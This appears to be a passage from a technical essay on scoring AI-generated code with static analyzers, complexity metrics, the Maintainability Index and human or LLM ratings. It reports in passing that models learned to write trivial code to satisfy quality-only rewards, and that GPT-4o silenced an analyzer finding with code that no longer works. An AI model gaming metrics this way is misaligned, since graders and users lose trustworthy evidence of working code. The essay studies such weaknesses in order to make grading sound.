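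On BaxBench, even the findings are uninformative, though a grader could have fixed this. The most common finding came from a Semgrep rule against servers that accept connections on every network address. The rule is sensible in general, but here it penalized programs for following their instructions, which required this setting so that the tests could reach the server.

RiskyPy is the exception, since a clean report there is informative. But its tasks were chosen to produce Bandit or Semgrep findings, and only 22 of the 211 programs had none. The judge is also an imperfect standard, as the two experts who checked it agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample.

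So a finding is evidence of a fault if the rule suits the task, but a lack of findings is usually weak evidence that a program has no faults. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that rules are good at catching dangerous code that is present, but a missing permission check often leaves no pattern to match. Vendors also choose to let some errors go undetected. According to AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later*, a summary of a paper by the makers of the analyzer Coverity, accepting missed errors had become close to standard in commercial tools.

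Some of it also comes from code that doesn't work. In the row-counting example, GPT-4o responded to Bandit's finding by replacing the table name with a placeholder, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`. SQLite, the database used here, does not accept placeholders for table names, so the new function always prints an error message instead of a count. Bandit reports no problem with the new function, and Blyth and colleagues describe the original problem as successfully resolved.

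Broken code also explains much of the result in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The researchers tested three methods meant to make models write secure code. CodeQL found no problem in 98.5% of the programs from one method, PromSec, but only 13.3% passed tests of both function and security, a ratio of 7.4.

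However, 60% of PromSec's programs did not run, and a third of those that ran passed. If CodeQL cleared the programs that ran at the same rate as the rest, the factor for running code would be about three. Some of the remaining failures may also have been wrong answers rather than security holes. Requiring programs to pass the tests before the analyzer's results count toward the grade would remove most of this problem.

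The exact factors should also be treated with caution. The same study reports higher success rates when programs must pass the tests and satisfy every analyzer than when they only have to pass the tests, which should be impossible. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. The direction of the result is believable, but "21 times" should not be used as a correction factor for current models.

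The study's comparison of the two analyzers may be more useful:

| Method | Flagged by CodeQL | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| SafeCoder | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| PromSec | 1.5% | 19.3% |

CodeQL makes PromSec look far safer than the other two methods, while Bandit shows hardly any difference. This may be because the programs are short and self-contained, so many of them probably contain no data source for CodeQL to trace, whereas Bandit can flag a suspicious line without tracing data. Using only one of these analyzers would have led to a conclusion that the other doesn't support.

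### Detecting code smells

Another problem with smell detectors is that people disagree about what counts as a smell. For example, a method has Feature Envy if it uses the data of other classes more than that of its own class, but each tool's developers have to decide how much more is too much.

Language models might do better than fixed limits. Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Strict Rules*, compared four models with four static tools on 268 pieces of Java code, using ratings by 76 final-year students as the standard. They summarize accuracy as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. (The main table appears to have precision and recall the wrong way round, but F1 is the same either way.)

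By this measure, a language model was the best single detector for five of the nine smells, and a static tool was best for the other four. Scores varied widely between detectors. On Feature Envy, for example, Llama-3.3 scored 0.71 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.11.

A detector that flags everything as a smell would also score well on this sample, which makes these scores less impressive. Its recall would be 1, and its precision would equal the share of real smells in the sample, which was high.

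| Smell | Real smells in sample | Best single detector (F1) | Calling everything a smell (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | 17 of 29 | Llama-3.3 (0.89) | 0.74 |
| Large Class | 20 of 30 | Llama-3.3 (0.88) | 0.80 |
| Intensive Coupling | 19 of 30 | DeepSeek-R1 (0.81) | 0.78 |
| Long Parameter List | 16 of 30 | Organic (0.73) | 0.70 |
| Feature Envy | 16 of 29 | Llama-3.3 (0.71) | 0.71 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 16 of 30 | JSpIRIT (0.69) | 0.70 |
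| Dispersed Coupling | 18 of 30 | JSpIRIT (0.73) | 0.75 |
| Long Method | 25 of 30 | GPT-5 mini (0.87) | 0.91 |
| Refused Bequest | 10 of 30 | JSpIRIT (0.45) | 0.50 |

The best detector clearly beats the indiscriminate one only for Data Class and Large Class. For five of the nine smells, its F1 score is at most about 0.01 higher. This doesn't prove that the detectors are useless, because F1 doesn't count clean code correctly identified as clean, and a normal project contains far more of it. But the study provides little support for including, say, a Refused Bequest count in a grade.

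Souza and colleagues also combined four models and two tools by vote, counting a smell if at least three of the six reported it. Voting beat the best single detector on three smells and tied on two. They chose the threshold of three after trying others on the same data, so the advantage may shrink on new code. The models in the study are well behind today's best, and stronger ones might do better on smells that depend on context.

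*A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodríguez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely a model is to generate a given smell. This estimate could help in comparing models, but it is less suited to deciding whether to accept a particular change.

### A procedure for choosing tools and rules

The choice of tools depends largely on the programming language. SpotBugs and Infer's Java checks don't apply to Python, for which the realistic candidates are Pylint or Ruff, MyPy, Bandit or Semgrep, and CodeQL if the model writes whole applications that data can flow through.

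The next step is to list the faults the grade should cover, before looking at any tool's rules. The shop might want to know about swallowed errors, variables without a value, copied branches and SQL injection. Each fault needs at least one rule, and preferably only one. If Pylint and Ruff both report the same bare `except:`, a simple tally counts one fault twice. Agreement between tools also doesn't necessarily confirm a finding. Lunghi and colleagues note that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, and the two tools' results rise and fall together. So if somebody had improved code with one of these tools, the other would be a poor independent measure of it.

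Most of the remaining rules should go. With default settings, Pylint reports missing documentation in both versions of the shipping function, so that rule doesn't help distinguish them. Rules that contradict the task, like the one about network addresses, penalize code for doing what the task requires. Other rules give results that depend on the grading machine. In Blyth and colleagues' study, "unable to import" was the second most common finding left after revision, with 746 cases. It often means only that nobody installed the package on that machine. Installing the packages is better than dropping the rule, because models sometimes import packages that don't exist. Whoever prunes the rules should finish before seeing any model's results, because afterward it is too easy to remove rules that lower a favored model's score.

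The exact configuration then has to stay fixed, because a tool's name is not enough to reproduce a result. *StaAgent* (2025) lists 704 SonarQube rules for Java, while Sabra and colleagues' default set had about 550. CodeQL offers three standard configurations for Java, and *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) criticizes an earlier comparison with CodeQL for not disclosing which one it used. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) is a good model. It gives the CodeQL version (2.25.4), the query package version, the suite's name and the number of queries in the suite (124). It also states that it counts alerts rather than paths, which matters because one alert can contain several paths. Lunghi and colleagues froze a copy of their 225 Semgrep rules and fixed the minimum severity that counted.

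Before using the configuration, the grader should test it on planted faults. Version A is a good starting point because it is clean. Each copy of it gets one fault, such as a bare `except:`, a shared default list or a query built from text, with several variants of each. The expected finding should appear in the faulty copy and disappear when the fault is repaired, the same criterion Liu and colleagues used for real bugs. Running the configuration on the original Version A shows how many findings it produces on clean code.

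Testing several variants of a fault matters because a rule may recognize only the textbook form. If a tool detects all of 20 representative variants, its recall for that kind of fault is above 86% with 95% confidence. If it detects all of only three, the lower bound at the same confidence is 37%.

Some planted faults should be ones that the tools are expected to miss, such as changing the German base fee from 4.0 to 40.0 or removing a check that the customer is logged in. The grade needs a test for each fault the tools do miss, because more static-analysis rules are unlikely to help.

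## Computing complexity and maintainability scores

Complexity and maintainability scores give a count, or combine several counts, whereas Pylint's `too-many-branches` rule only flags code that exceeds a limit. The formulas are short enough to work out by hand for both versions of the shipping function, and doing so shows how much of a score can come from code length alone.

### Cyclomatic complexity

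Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It treats a function as a graph, in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible step from one block to another:

`G = edges − nodes + 2`

Version A has three blocks: the lines up to the `if`, the discount and the `return`. Three edges connect them, because the program can go from the `if` to the discount, from the `if` straight to the `return`, or from the discount to the `return`. So G = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2.

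G equals the number of decision points plus one, so there is no need to draw the graph. Version B has three country checks, three membership checks and an exception handler, so G = 8. Pylint's count of ten was higher because it includes each `else`.

McCabe also meant cyclomatic complexity as a guide to testing. It counts the independent paths through a function, and his method requires one test for each. Version B has eight such paths, so the shop's four assertions are far too few. There is less support for using the number to measure quality. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of metrics for research software, calls it an indicator of structure and "not a validated measure of actual maintainability".

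### Halstead volume

Maurice Halstead's volume, from 1977, counts symbols instead of branches. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `+`, and operands are the names and values they act on. If N is the total number of operators and operands, and η is the number of different ones, then

`V = N × log₂ η`

Deciding what to count is the hard part. Radon, a common Python tool for these metrics, counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. It treats an intermediate result, such as the product in `base + per_kg * weight_kg`, as a separate operand.

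| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, total | 3 | 18 |
| Operands, total | 6 | 36 |
| Different operators | 2 | 3 |
| Different operands | 6 | 19 |
| Volume | 9 × log₂ 8 = 27 | 54 × log₂ 22 ≈ 241 |

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) count every keyword, bracket and comma as an operator. Counting this way gives a volume of about 154 for Version A's function and 575 for Version B's, which is less than four times as large. Under Radon's rule, Version B's volume is nine times Version A's. Volumes from different tools are therefore not comparable, even for identical code.

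### The Maintainability Index

In the early 1990s Paul Oman, Jack Hagemeister and colleagues fitted a formula to engineers' ratings of a small number of Hewlett-Packard systems. The best-known form has four metrics:

`MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin(√(2.4 C))`

V, G and L are the average Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code per module, and C is the share of lines that are comments. Higher is better. For its Visual Studio editor, Microsoft dropped the comment term and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 100:

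`MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171)`

Some methods still use an index of this form, for example *PreMaQ* (2026), which predicts the quality of code before a model writes it. Radon also rescales the index but keeps the comment term, treating the percentage of comment lines as an angle in degrees and converting it to radians.

That conversion matters because the value goes inside a sine. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses the index in a training reward, defines C simply as the percentage of comment lines. If a programmer took that definition literally, a file with 1% comments would gain 50 points on the original scale and a file with 9% would lose 50.

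The next table uses Radon's operator counts and counts only lines that contain code. For Version A, the maintainability score without the comment term is 171 − 5.2 × 3.296 − 0.23 × 2 − 16.2 × 2.485, or 113.1, which rescales to 66.2.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Volume V | 27 | 241 |
| Cyclomatic complexity G | 2 | 8 |
| Lines of code L | 12 | 21 |
| Comments | 1 | 0 |
| Original four-metric index | 134.8 | 91.3 |
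| Rescaled index, no comment term | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Radon's formula | 82.5 | 53.4 |

(Radon itself counts logical lines, which shrinks the five-line price table, so its actual output for Version A would be a few points higher.)

Without the comment term, Version A scores 12.8 points higher than Version B. Volume accounts for 6.7 of those points, line count for 5.3, and Version B's six extra decision points for 0.8, though they are the main reason it is unpleasant to read.

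The comment term affects the score more than all of that. Version A's single comment adds 16 points to its score under Radon's formula. Adding one comment to Version B, even one as uninformative as `# code`, would raise its score from 53.4 to 66.0, almost exactly Version A's score without its comment.

### Cognitive Complexity

SonarSource designed Cognitive Complexity to reflect how hard code is to follow. Each `if`, `elif`, `else`, loop and exception handler adds 1, and so does each run of the same logical operator. An `if`, loop or handler inside another such structure adds 1 more for every level of nesting around it. An `else` or `elif` adds nothing extra for nesting, and a `try` adds nothing at all.

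Version A has one `if`, so it scores 1. In Version B, each country check adds 1, the membership check inside it adds 2, and the `else` adds 1. The three countries add 12 in total, and the handler adds 1, so Version B scores 13.

Version A is simpler by all four scores, but an edit can improve one score and worsen another. Suppose a developer flattens Version B into six conditions in a row, starting with `if country == "DE" and is_member` and `elif country == "DE"`. Cognitive Complexity falls from 13 to 10 because the nesting is gone. Cyclomatic complexity rises from 8 to 11 because Radon and many other tools count every `and` as a decision.

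The usual fix for the bug that has all customers sharing one list makes all four scores worse. It sets the default to `None` and creates a new list inside the function when the caller hasn't supplied one, which takes an extra `if`.

### SonarQube's debt ratio and letter rating

SonarQube attaches an estimated repair time to each maintainability finding. The technical-debt ratio divides the total by what the code would supposedly cost to write, at a default of 30 minutes per line:

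`debt ratio = repair minutes / (30 × lines of code)`

A ratio of up to 5% earns an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C and up to 50% a D. Anything higher is an E.

*Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) gives figures for three wildlife apps of similar length made by Lovable, a service that builds whole web applications from a description. SonarQube estimated 215 minutes of repairs for one app with 5,781 lines and 1,782 minutes for another with 5,697. Their debt ratios are 0.12% and 1.04%, so both get an A, although one needs eight times as much repair work. The worse app could have nearly five times its current debt before dropping to a B. The two apps also have almost the same total Cognitive Complexity, 237 for the worse app and 225 for the better one.

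Longer code is allowed more repair time before it loses its A rating. Version A can need up to 18 minutes of repairs and keep the rating, while Version B, which does the same job in more lines, can need up to 31.

### Code Health

CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis, has a composite score called Code Health that runs from 1 to 10. It combines more than two dozen factors, most of them code smells such as deep nesting, duplicated code and functions with too many responsibilities. CodeScene's documentation describes the smells and the score ranges for healthy and unhealthy files, but not the exact weights and limits used to calculate the score.

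So nobody outside the company can calculate Version B's Code Health by hand, though its nesting and repetition would presumably lower the score. A grader can still use the score to compare programs, but if a tool update changes the scores, outsiders have no formula to check them against.

### A perfect score for doing nothing

In the Maintainability Index, volume and lines only ever subtract points, so the score rises as code shrinks. Halving both adds almost nine points out of 100, whatever the code does. Here is a much shorter shipping function:

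```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, is_member):
    return weight_kg * 3
```

The stub's one operator and two operands give a volume of 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.8. With two lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1, its maintainability index is 88.6. The stub scores better than Version A on all four measures, even with Version A's comment included. But it ignores two of its three inputs and passes only two of the four tests, both by luck.

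If the body is just `pass`, there are no operators, so the volume is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Radon therefore skips the calculation and returns 100.

Models do produce output like this. DeepSeek-Coder returned an empty answer for 19,071 of the 221,795 Java functions that Improta and colleagues requested. Kadam also found studies in which models learned to write trivial code because the training reward measured only quality.

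Comparing the code with a reference solution doesn't help if the comparison only penalizes extra complexity. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an evaluation of models that repair bugs, scores the maintainability of a patch as

`M = exp(−0.15 × max(0, G of patch − G of reference fix))`

With Version A as the reference, Version B would get exp(−0.9), or 0.41, and the stub would get the full 1.0. Its failed tests would make no difference, because every patch that compiles receives a maintainability score.

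*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a simple safeguard, which is to score an agent that does nothing and reject any headline metric on which the real agent doesn't beat it. In that project's work on moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, an empty migration had outscored the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point. One of these, which compared the behavior of the old and new code, rated two empty outputs as perfectly similar.

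CQBench, a benchmark from Improta and colleagues, instead accepts a program only if its length or Halstead volume is at least 10% of the human reference's. This rule excludes empty files, but the two-line stub would pass because it is a third as long as Version A's function. Pylint would report the stub's two unused arguments, which none of the complexity scores can detect.

### Human and AI code of different lengths

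Short code that works gets the same bonus, which distorts comparisons between authors. Improta and colleagues collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories. They then had DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C) each write every function from its signature and description. The table gives the human average first and the average of the three models second. The last column follows from the others, since cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one.

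| Language | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume | Maintainability Index | Decision points per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 611 / 274 | 60.6 / 68.5 | 24 / 22 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 602 / 297 | 59.8 / 66.7 | 19 / 16 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 1,030 / 400 | 52.1 / 62.2 | 19 / 20 |

The models' code scores higher on the maintainability index in all three languages. Improta and colleagues warn against concluding that it is more maintainable, because the formula automatically favors short functions. The data support their warning. Applying the formula to the average volumes, complexities and lengths gives predicted gaps of 9.0, 8.0 and 11.2 points, close to the actual gaps of 7.9, 6.9 and 10.2.

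Most of the difference in cyclomatic complexity between human and AI code disappears in the last column, which adjusts for function length. The adjustment is rough because it uses averages. The study did not compare the complexity of human and AI functions of equal length.

What it did adjust for length is how well the scores predict analyzer findings (from Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy, without their style rules). The results for human-written Java are typical:

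| Score | Correlation with number of findings | After controlling for lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about +0.49 | +0.13 |
| Nesting depth | about +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about +0.49 | +0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Long functions have more findings and worse scores, and the maintainability index adds very little information once a function's length is known. Security findings were even harder to predict. After adjusting for length, no correlation with them exceeded 0.21 for any author in any language.

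The relationship was reversed in one case, DeepSeek-Coder's Python programs. Those with a higher maintainability index tended to have more findings about the design of functions and classes (+0.49 after controlling for length), probably because the model wrapped simple code in unnecessary classes.

Style separated human from AI code much better than complexity did. Improta and colleagues replaced all names and values with placeholders and trained simple statistical models to predict each symbol from the few before it. AI code was more predictable than human code, and code from the three AI systems was more alike than it was like human code. Predictability may help to detect AI code, but it doesn't necessarily make code good or bad.

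Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI functions were so short because the models left out error handling and edge cases. That is plausible, but the study relied on static analysis and did not test what the functions do. The descriptions were also brief, averaging 25 to 39 tokens, and may not have mentioned cases that the original developer knew about.

Newer models may not have this habit. On 600 tasks from CQBench, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, wrote functions 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Its code had 933 findings in total, against 947 for the human code.

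### Scores before a change and correctness after it

A change request, like the shop's new member discount, can also test these scores. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) did this with a benchmark of more than 500 Python problems. After a system has written a program, the requirements change to include a new feature, a different interface, another data structure or better error handling. GPT-4o-mini then edits the program, and tests for the new requirements show whether the edit worked.

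The table shows results on one set of contest problems. All four systems use GPT-4o-mini to write the original program as well, but Wang and colleagues' own MaintainCoder, AgentCoder and MapCoder divide the work among several agents.

| System | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Pass@5 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% |
| AgentCoder | 62.5 | 7.28 | 18.2% |
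| MapCoder | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% |
| MaintainCoder | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% |

AgentCoder and MapCoder both have a better maintainability index than GPT-4o-mini alone, but worse cyclomatic complexity. Under the index's formula, MapCoder's extra complexity lowers its score by less than 0.2 points, which slightly shorter code would more than offset.

Despite their better maintainability index, AgentCoder's programs were not easier to change correctly. Across the study's three main problem sets, AgentCoder and MapCoder had a higher index than GPT-4o-mini alone in five of six comparisons, but correctness after the change was lower in four of those five. Wang and colleagues conclude that static metrics fail to reflect maintainability.

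Their own tables are kinder to the metrics than that. With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o-mini for the original programs, AgentCoder and MapCoder had a lower index in all six comparisons, and correctness was lower in all six too. The tables cover 17 systems and settings, enough to calculate some rough correlations with pass@5 after the change:

| Problem set | Cyclomatic complexity | Maintainability Index |
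|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (contest problems) | −0.77 | +0.61 |
| xCodeEval (contest problems) | −0.75 | +0.34 |
| APPS (mixed difficulty) | +0.12 | −0.27 |

On contest problems, systems that wrote less branching code tended to produce programs that still worked after a change. This pattern holds without MaintainCoder's own results, though the two correlations weaken to −0.73 and −0.69. The maintainability index is a poorer guide than the count of decisions used to calculate it, and neither is much use on APPS.

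Pass@5 is an imperfect measure of maintainability because an edited program may well be wrong if the original was. The study compares initial correctness, but not for AgentCoder or MapCoder.

Length distorts another of the study's measures, the share of lines that the edit changed. On the problems in the first table, the edits changed a similar number of lines in MaintainCoder's programs (17.4) and GPT-4o-mini's (16.6), but these made up 23% of the lines in MaintainCoder's programs and 90% in GPT-4o-mini's. The shares differ because MaintainCoder's programs seem to have been about four times as long.

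### Averages and cut-offs

Averaging scores across a project's functions and files can hide the worst ones. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a Python library written by AI agents had an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.6, with a worst case of 47. One function with a complexity of 47 and nine with a complexity of 1 would have the same average, but the nine simple functions would not make the complex one any easier to change.

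The library's average Maintainability Index fell from 82 to 70 as the code tripled in size, which *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* describes as a mild decline. The drop may not reflect lower quality, because the index falls as files get longer. Tripling every file's length and volume without changing its style would lower the score by about 14 points, while splitting every file in half would raise it by almost nine. Researchers have separate measures of verbosity and structural erosion for code that agents keep extending.

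Cut-offs are no more reliable, since version B passes all the usual ones. Its cyclomatic complexity of 8 is below McCabe's suggested limit of 10, and its Cognitive Complexity of 13 is below SonarQube's default limit of 15. Its maintainability index of 53 falls in Radon's top rank, A, which covers all scores from 20 up.

Older cut-offs for the index, which count scores below 65 as low maintainability and scores above 85 as high, belong to its original scale. On the 0-to-100 scale, they become 38 and 50. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) applied the cut-off of 65 to programs that models had translated from C to Rust. The translations scored 38 to 39 when the model was given only the C code and 45 to 49 when it was given only a written specification, so all of them failed. On the 0-to-100 scale, the same scores would all fall in the middle band, between 38 and 50.

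The study calls its index the "SEI" version, which normally means the original scale, so 65 is probably the right cut-off. But every program fails that cut-off, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The difference between the two groups of translations is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation because the study found that the models wrote the most code when they saw only the C source. Any table of these scores should therefore include lines of code.

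## Checking the scores against human judgement

The Maintainability Index began as a formula fitted to engineers' ratings, but such comparison with human opinion is rare. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites reports that researchers had validated as few as twelve of the hundreds of metrics in use.

In existing checks, correlations between automated scores and human judgment range from almost zero to −0.81. Much of that variation seems to come from who judged the code and which programs they judged, rather than from the tools.

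### Four things to compare with a score

The easiest human measure to collect is a rating, where a developer reads Version B of the shipping function and gives it, say, 2 out of 5. Comprehension time is how long the developer takes to work out what the function does with a given input, and comprehension accuracy is whether the answer is right. For example, if asked what Version B charges for a parcel to France, a fair number of people would probably say that it crashes. Maintenance effort is the time it takes to make a real change, such as adding the new member discount. It is the closest measure of maintainability, but by far the hardest to collect.

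The four measures can disagree. Somebody may find Version B ugly and still answer quickly because it spells out every case. A careful reader may get a hard question right by spending longer on it, so the difficulty affects the time but not the accuracy.

### Correlation and kappa

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their order. Suppose five programs have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 findings, and a developer rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Spearman's correlation is −1, but Pearson's is −0.75 because the program with 40 findings lies far from the line through the other four. Finding counts often have outliers like that, so Spearman's is usually the safer choice.

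Neither correlation shows whether two raters give the same scores. For that, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Correcting for chance can greatly reduce the measured agreement between raters. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a project's contribution rules, two raters reviewed 150 automated checks and agreed on 94.0% of them. But one rater accepted 135 checks and the other 128, and two people accepting at random at those rates would agree 78.3% of the time. Kappa, the corrected figure, is therefore (0.940 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783), or 0.72.

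*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write new static-analysis rules, compared an LLM judge with the majority vote of three people on 600 yes-or-no items. The judge matched the majority on 92.7% of items, a slightly lower rate of agreement than that of the two raters above. But yes and no were almost equally common, so chance agreement was only 50.6% and kappa was 0.85. Kappas are hard to compare unless the samples have a similar mix of good and bad items.

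Plain kappa treats a near miss on a five-point scale like a complete disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each difference by its square:

`κw = 1 − (mean squared difference, same program) / (mean squared difference, random pairs)`

A kappa for ratings is hard to interpret unless the study says whether it is weighted. Suppose one rater gives four programs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's correlation is 1 because both rank the programs in the same order, but plain kappa is −0.23 because they never give the same score. Quadratically weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreements into account. The mean squared difference between their scores is 1, against 3.5 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. This better describes two raters who differ only in strictness. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) had a model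 rate code review comments on a ten-point scale and found much higher agreement with people on weighted kappa than on plain kappa.

### Human-written code

Muñoz Barón and colleagues gathered the data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets, mostly in Java. Nine of the experiments recorded time, and only four asked for ratings. The researchers computed each snippet's Cognitive Complexity with SonarQube, averaged the human results for each snippet, and pooled the correlations across experiments.

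| Human measure | Experiments | Snippets | Range of correlations | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand | 9 | 327 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Correctness of answers | 6 | 269 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 |

If the score works, the correlations with correctness and ratings should be negative and the other two positive. All four pooled correlations have the expected sign, but only the one for time is large. The score accounts for about 29% of the variation in average reading time between snippets (a correlation of 0.54) and about 8% of the variation in ratings. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suspect that people made up for difficult code by reading it longer, which would explain why their answers were only slightly less accurate.

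These raw correlations are not adjusted for length, and longer code usually takes longer to read even when it is simple. Most of the snippets were also very simple. In nine of the ten experiments, the median Cognitive Complexity was 4 or lower, and only three experiments included any snippet as complex as Version B, which scores 13.

Some of the wide ranges come from small experiments. One used only six snippets, and a sample that small could easily show a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9 when the true value is 0.54.

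An earlier experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues found far worse results for metrics in general. They tested 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, using 50 Java snippets and 63 professional developers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one metric reached a correlation of 0.11 with time, and that eight correlated weakly with ratings, the strongest at −0.13.

The two results may be more compatible than they look. Some of the 121 metrics described the developer, such as experience, which makes sense only if each person's answer is a separate data point. Muñoz Barón and colleagues instead averaged across people before calculating correlations. Suppose the snippet accounts for a tenth of the variation in individual reading times, and the rest depends on who is reading. A score that correlates at 0.54 with the snippets' true average times would then correlate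 at only 0.17 with individual times. The averaged figure is more relevant to grading, where the average reader matters more than any one reader. But a score that correlates fairly well with average times may still predict poorly how long a particular developer will need.

Dag Sjøberg and colleagues measured maintenance effort directly in a 2013 study. They hired six professional developers to change four Java systems that did the same job, and a plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each file. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes, they found that none of the twelve code smells they examined was associated with significantly more effort, and Refused Bequest was associated with less. With only six developers, the study could have missed modest effects, but file size and the number of changes accounted for nearly all the effort that the statistical model explained.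 Length similarly explained away the Maintainability Index in the study by Improta and colleagues.

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared maintainability scores with experts' assessments of human-written code. CodeScene's Code Health had a higher F1 score than the average individual expert and matched the best machine-learning models. Microsoft's version of the Maintainability Index was moderately accurate, and SonarQube produced many false positives. Markus Borg, the first author, worked for CodeScene, so an independent replication would be useful.

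To beat the average expert, a tool's score only has to be closer to the experts' combined verdict than a typical expert's score is. This is less impressive than it sounds, because experts disagree, so a typical expert will differ from any combined verdict on a fair number of files.

### Kadam's ratings of AI-generated code

All of that evidence comes from code that people wrote, and it may not apply to AI-generated code. Kadam cites 2024 work by Sergeyuk and colleagues that found only a limited correlation between developers' ratings of AI-generated Java and the scores from readability models trained on human code.

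Kadam's rating study is the largest recent source of evidence here. Before looking at any automated scores, he chose 440 outputs, 110 from each of four models. They were spread across benchmarks and included both plain generation and ten ways of improving code. He rated each output from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, using a rubric that described the points on the scale. A second rater, an engineer, scored 383 of the outputs, and three more engineers scored a subset of 114.

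Neither main rater knew the model, the technique or any automated score, and the second rater did not see Kadam's ratings. Kadam acknowledges that the blinding was incomplete because some techniques leave a recognizable style, such as planning comments.

The table shows how far the different scores agree. The two LLM judges are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Compared scores | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
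|---|---|---|
| Kadam and SonarQube's maintainability findings | | −0.81 |
| Kadam and the Claude judge | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Kadam and the second rater | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Mean of both raters and the Claude judge | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mean of both raters and the three further engineers | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| The three further engineers and the Claude judge | | 0.67 |
| The two LLM judges | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The figure of −0.81 rests on the ratings of one person, Kadam, who also chose and configured the analyzers. He concludes from these ratings that the automated measures track human judgment and not only the analyzer's own rules. But his ratings track the number of findings more closely than they track another engineer's ratings of the same code.

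The other raters aren't very independent. All four work at Kadam's company, Cerby, which also funded the study. Colleagues may well share a house style, so raters from elsewhere could agree less with Kadam and with the analyzer than these did.

Length is another possible explanation, since the finding count is a total and is not adjusted for program length. In Kadam's results, programs that a model had revised in response to analyzer findings had far fewer findings, yet the raters did not score them higher. This is a hint that the findings themselves do not affect the ratings. Much of the correlation may therefore come from differences between tasks, with long and difficult ones producing both more findings and lower ratings.

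### LLM judges

An LLM judge can rate thousands of programs for much less than a panel of engineers would cost. It can also consider problems such as misleading names, which few analyzer rules cover.

The evidence on LLM judges is as mixed as the evidence on analyzers. Kadam reports that on the CoReEval benchmark, LLM readability scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings of Java code. An older static readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues did better, at 0.31. In Python the correlation was close to zero, at 0.02.

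Kadam's judges did far better. Self-preference is unlikely to be the main reason. Although Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a quarter of the rated programs and might favor its own style, GPT-6.1 Sol, from a different company, correlated with the human ratings almost as well, at 0.74. Newer models may be better judges. Kadam also corrected the judges' scores for length, which matters because LLM judges tend to favor longer answers.

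A judge whose scores correlate well with human judgement can still be very sensitive to superficial edits. Kadam cites an experiment by Moon and colleagues in which every judge they tested changed its scores after such edits, including renamed variables and added comments. Renaming variables can make code more readable, but a score that changes with any added comment has the same weakness as the Maintainability Index.

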